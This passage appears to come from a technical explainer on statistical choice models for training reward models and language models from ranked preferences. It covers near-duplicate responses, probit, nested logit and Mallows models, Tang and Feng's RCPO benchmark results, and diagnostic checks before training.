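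For example, suppose 60% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C, another 15% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, B, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. When labellers compare all pairs equally often, the logistic fit scores A 0.07 higher than B. If the developer adds a near-copy of C and labellers again compare all pairs equally often, B scores 0.11 higher than A. Labellers' preferences between A and B haven't changed, but B beats C more often than A does, and adding the near-copy counts that advantage twice.

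This happens because the fit matches each response's average win rate. Procaccia and colleagues connect this average to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below it. The Borda count is known to be vulnerable to duplicate candidates.

Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is to give less weight to responses that resemble others in the dataset. In the example, giving C and its copy half the normal weight each restores the original rewards. They prove that adding near-copies to the data changes the weighted fit only a little. They also tested it on answers to one prompt, using language models as the labellers and neural networks as the reward models. The added copies affected the standard fit much more than the weighted one.

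The weights require a measure of similarity, such as the distance between two responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Embeddings can put "Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize" very close to "Oppenheimer never won a Nobel Prize", so a developer should check that labellers treat responses with close embeddings alike. The theory also assumes that every pair of responses appears in the data, which is rarely true of language-model datasets.

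### Correlated noise and the multinomial probit

The most direct way to model near-copies is to let their errors correlate. In a multinomial probit, the perceived values of all the responses have a joint normal distribution:

(U_1, …, U_K) ~ N(r, Σ)

The covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of each error and the correlation between every two errors. This extends the correlation in Thurstone's general law from pairs to longer lists. If A, A′ and B have equal rewards and equal variances, only the errors of A and A′ are correlated, and ρ is their correlation, then B comes first with probability

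¼ + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2)/(2π)

The table shows this probability and the reward that a Plackett-Luce fit would give B.

| Correlation between A and A′ | B comes first | Fitted reward, best response only | Fitted reward, full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 38% | +0.22 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | 45% | +0.49 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.69 | −0.25 |

The full-ranking loss is less sensitive to similarity between responses than the top-choice loss at every correlation. Moderate similarity causes a moderate error, so a developer needn't worry much about responses that share only a general approach.

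Every pair in this example splits 50–50 whatever the correlation is, so pairwise votes contain no information about it. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove more generally that, for three or more items, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances produce exactly the same pairwise probabilities. Collecting more pairwise votes doesn't help, but asking labellers to choose the best of three does. The probability of the order i, j, k equals the probability that j beats k minus the probability that j is the best of all three. Best-of-three choices and pairwise votes together therefore give the probabilities of all six orders, which determine the means and correlations up to the usual shift and scale.

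For three items, a Thurstone model with correlated noise has two reward gaps and, once the scale is fixed, two free covariance parameters. Three pairwise probabilities can't determine these four unknowns. The probabilities of the six possible rankings add up to 1, so they provide five independent numbers, which could be enough.

The covariance matrix is the main obstacle for a reward model. Its size grows with the square of the number of responses, and it has no entries for a new response. A developer could calculate the correlations from embeddings and fit only one or two parameters, but this assumes that similar text leads to similar errors. Training on rankings also requires the slower simulation described in the previous section.

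### Nested logit

Nested logit is cheaper because it has a closed form. The developer sorts the responses into groups, or nests, and errors correlate only within a nest. For a nest g with a parameter τ between 0 and 1, let

W_g = (Σ e^(r_j/τ))^τ

where the sum covers the responses in the nest. The probability that the favourite comes from nest g is W_g divided by the sum of W over all nests. Within the nest, the labeller picks response i with probability proportional to e^(r_i/τ). With τ = 1 this is Luce's choice rule again. As τ approaches 0, copies share a single vote.

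If A and A′ form one nest and B is alone, B comes first with probability 1/(1 + 2^τ). This is 33% for τ = 1, 41% for τ = 0.5 and nearly 50% for τ close to 0.

For pairs, nested logit keeps the logistic link but rescales the reward difference when both responses are in the same nest. The preference probability is F(r_A − r_B) for two responses from different nests and F((r_A − r_A′)/τ) for two from the same nest. When τ is small, labellers are more consistent about small differences between near-copies, because the shared error cancels. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would therefore overestimate the difference in quality.

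Nested logit requires the developer to choose the nests, and a response that resembles members of two groups doesn't fit neatly into either. It also has no simple product formula for full rankings. Multiplying its choice probabilities from the top of the list down gives a usable model, but that model differs from the one the correlated errors imply.

### Mallows models

Mallows models drop the random errors. They start from one central ranking and make other rankings less probable the further they are from it:

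P(ranking) ∝ φ^(distance from the central ranking)

The dispersion φ is between 0 and 1, and a smaller φ means that labellers agree more closely. Most versions require a sum over all possible rankings to calculate the probability of a choice. Tang and Feng use a version called Mallows-RMJ, whose distance measure avoids this. If m of the K responses on offer are above response i in the central ranking, the labeller picks i with probability

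φ^m / (1 + φ + … + φ^(K−1))

With φ = 0.5, the better of two responses wins 67% of the time whether it is slightly or vastly better, so the model doesn't represent the size of reward gaps. It also violates IIA, because the odds that the best response is ranked first rather than the worst are 2 to 1 when only those two are ranked and 4 to 1 when a third response of intermediate quality is added.

However, a model can violate IIA and still have the near-copy problem. For the rankings of A, A′ and B, the most probable central ranking under Mallows-RMJ puts B first, whether the data are top choices or full rankings. Concern about copies is therefore not a reason to choose this model.

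### Ranked choice training in practice

Tang and Feng used both Plackett-Luce and Mallows-RMJ to train language models directly, as DPO does with Bradley-Terry. They call the general method ranked choice preference optimisation (RCPO). The likelihood can come from any choice model whose probabilities depend only on the rewards and whose gradient is simple enough to compute.

The exact Mallows loss counts how many responses the policy puts in the wrong order. Since a count gives no useful gradient, Tang and Feng replace it with a smooth function. For one pair, the loss becomes

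−log φ(x) · 1/(1 + e^(βΔ))

where Δ is again the margin of the chosen response over the rejected one. The dispersion φ(x) differs between prompts, and they estimate it from how uncertain the language model is about each next word. Prompts with more predictable responses get more weight.

Apart from that weight, the gradient of this loss has magnitude 0.25 at a margin of zero but only 0.018 when βΔ is −4, where the logistic loss has a gradient of magnitude 0.98. Badly misranked pairs therefore have little effect on training with the smoothed loss, which may protect it against wrong labels.

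Tang and Feng fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct on about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The model being trained generated five responses to each prompt, and an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, ranked them. The pairwise methods used only the best and worst of the five. The baselines included DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO.

The table shows win rates for the Llama model. AlpacaEval 2 compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. Arena-Hard has 500 technical prompts. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers in every column except the last.

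| Choice model | Feedback per prompt | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry (DPO) | Best and worst | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 25.9% |
| Plackett-Luce | Best of five | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Plackett-Luce | Top two of five | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% | 24.9% |
| Mallows-RMJ | Best and worst | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% | 27.4% |
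| Mallows-RMJ | Best of five | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% | 25.4% |
| Mallows-RMJ | Top two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 25.8% |

Switching the choice model from DPO to Mallows on the same pairs raises the plain AlpacaEval win rate by 8.5 percentage points. Keeping the logit family but switching the feedback from pairs to the best of five responses raises it by 7.8 points. Making both changes, with the top two responses as feedback, raises it by 12.8 points, less than the sum of the separate gains. Under Plackett-Luce, also asking for the second-best response brought no clear benefit.

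Most of the advantage disappeared after the correction for length. DPO scored 41.2%, the five new methods scored between 39.2% and 42.0%, and SimPO did best with 44.2%. The new methods probably won many of their extra comparisons by writing longer answers. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, Mallows on pairs was the only new method to score higher than DPO, and their confidence intervals overlap. SimPO also beat DPO, with 27.2%. Results were similar for the other base models. On Mistral, Mallows with the top two had an uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate of 37.6%, compared with 19.9% for DPO, but their Arena-Hard scores were almost the same, at 16.9% and 16.8%.

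Tang and Feng also trained DPO on the pairs implied by each top-two ranking. This version scored 38.5% on AlpacaEval and 33.0% after length control, worse than ordinary DPO. They take this as a sign that splitting rankings into pairs wastes information, but overfitting could also explain it. Ranking the top two of five responses implies seven pairs, and training took 11.5 hours instead of 1.5, so the program apparently processed each pair separately. When OpenAI processed pairs from the same ranking separately, its reward model overfit.

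The results therefore support trying Mallows-RMJ as a training loss, but they don't show that it describes labellers better than Plackett-Luce. Mallows-RMJ changes both the shape of the loss and the weight of each prompt. The labels also came from a reward model that scores each response separately, so near-copies shared no momentary error, and the experiment can't test how the methods handle shared errors.

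### Checks before training on rankings

Merging near-copies is the simplest precaution. If labellers picked only a favourite, the developer adds together the votes for the copies, which in the Oppenheimer experiment would have given the GPT-4 answers 70% of the votes against 30%. If labellers ranked all the responses, the developer keeps one copy at random and deletes the others. Either correction returns B's reward to zero in the example with A and A′. Before merging, the developer should check that labellers split about evenly between the supposed copies, because a changed word can also introduce an error.

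Xu and colleagues suggest converting choices from longer lists into pairs, although they warn that this may have other flaws. The conversion helps only when the labeller has ranked the whole list. If the labeller named only a favourite, pairing it with each of the other responses gives B the same lead of 0.69 over A as Plackett-Luce does.

A developer who has full rankings can also fit the rewards separately to all pairs, to the top choices and to the complete rankings. If Plackett-Luce holds, the three sets of rewards should agree apart from sampling error, which the developer can estimate by resampling prompts. Differences suggest near-copies if responses with no close relatives in their list have higher rewards in the top-choice fit than in the pairwise fit, and lower ones in the full-ranking fit. Even without near-copies, Gaussian noise causes small differences, such as the 1.11 and 1.19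 in the previous section.

The most direct test is to have some labellers choose between A and B and others choose from A, A′ and B, then compare the odds of B over A in the two groups. If A and A′ share all of their error, about 160 votes in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference in the odds. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it takes about 1,500 votes in each group. Developers can pool votes from many prompts as long as they compare the odds within each prompt. They should also shuffle the order of the responses, because adding a response also changes the positions of the others.

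This test also matters when language models act as labellers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested open-weight and frontier models on six standard conditions for rational choice, using choices between portfolios. IIA was the weakest of the six across all the models. Preference cycles were rare, with transitivity scores from 0.957 to 1.000. A labelling model can therefore pass a test for cycles and still give different odds between two responses when a third is added to the list.

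If the odds do change, the cause may be shared errors or differences in taste between labellers, and the test can't separate the two. Plackett-Luce is wrong in both cases. The developer can then collect pairs, split full rankings into all their pairs, or merge the copies and repeat the test.
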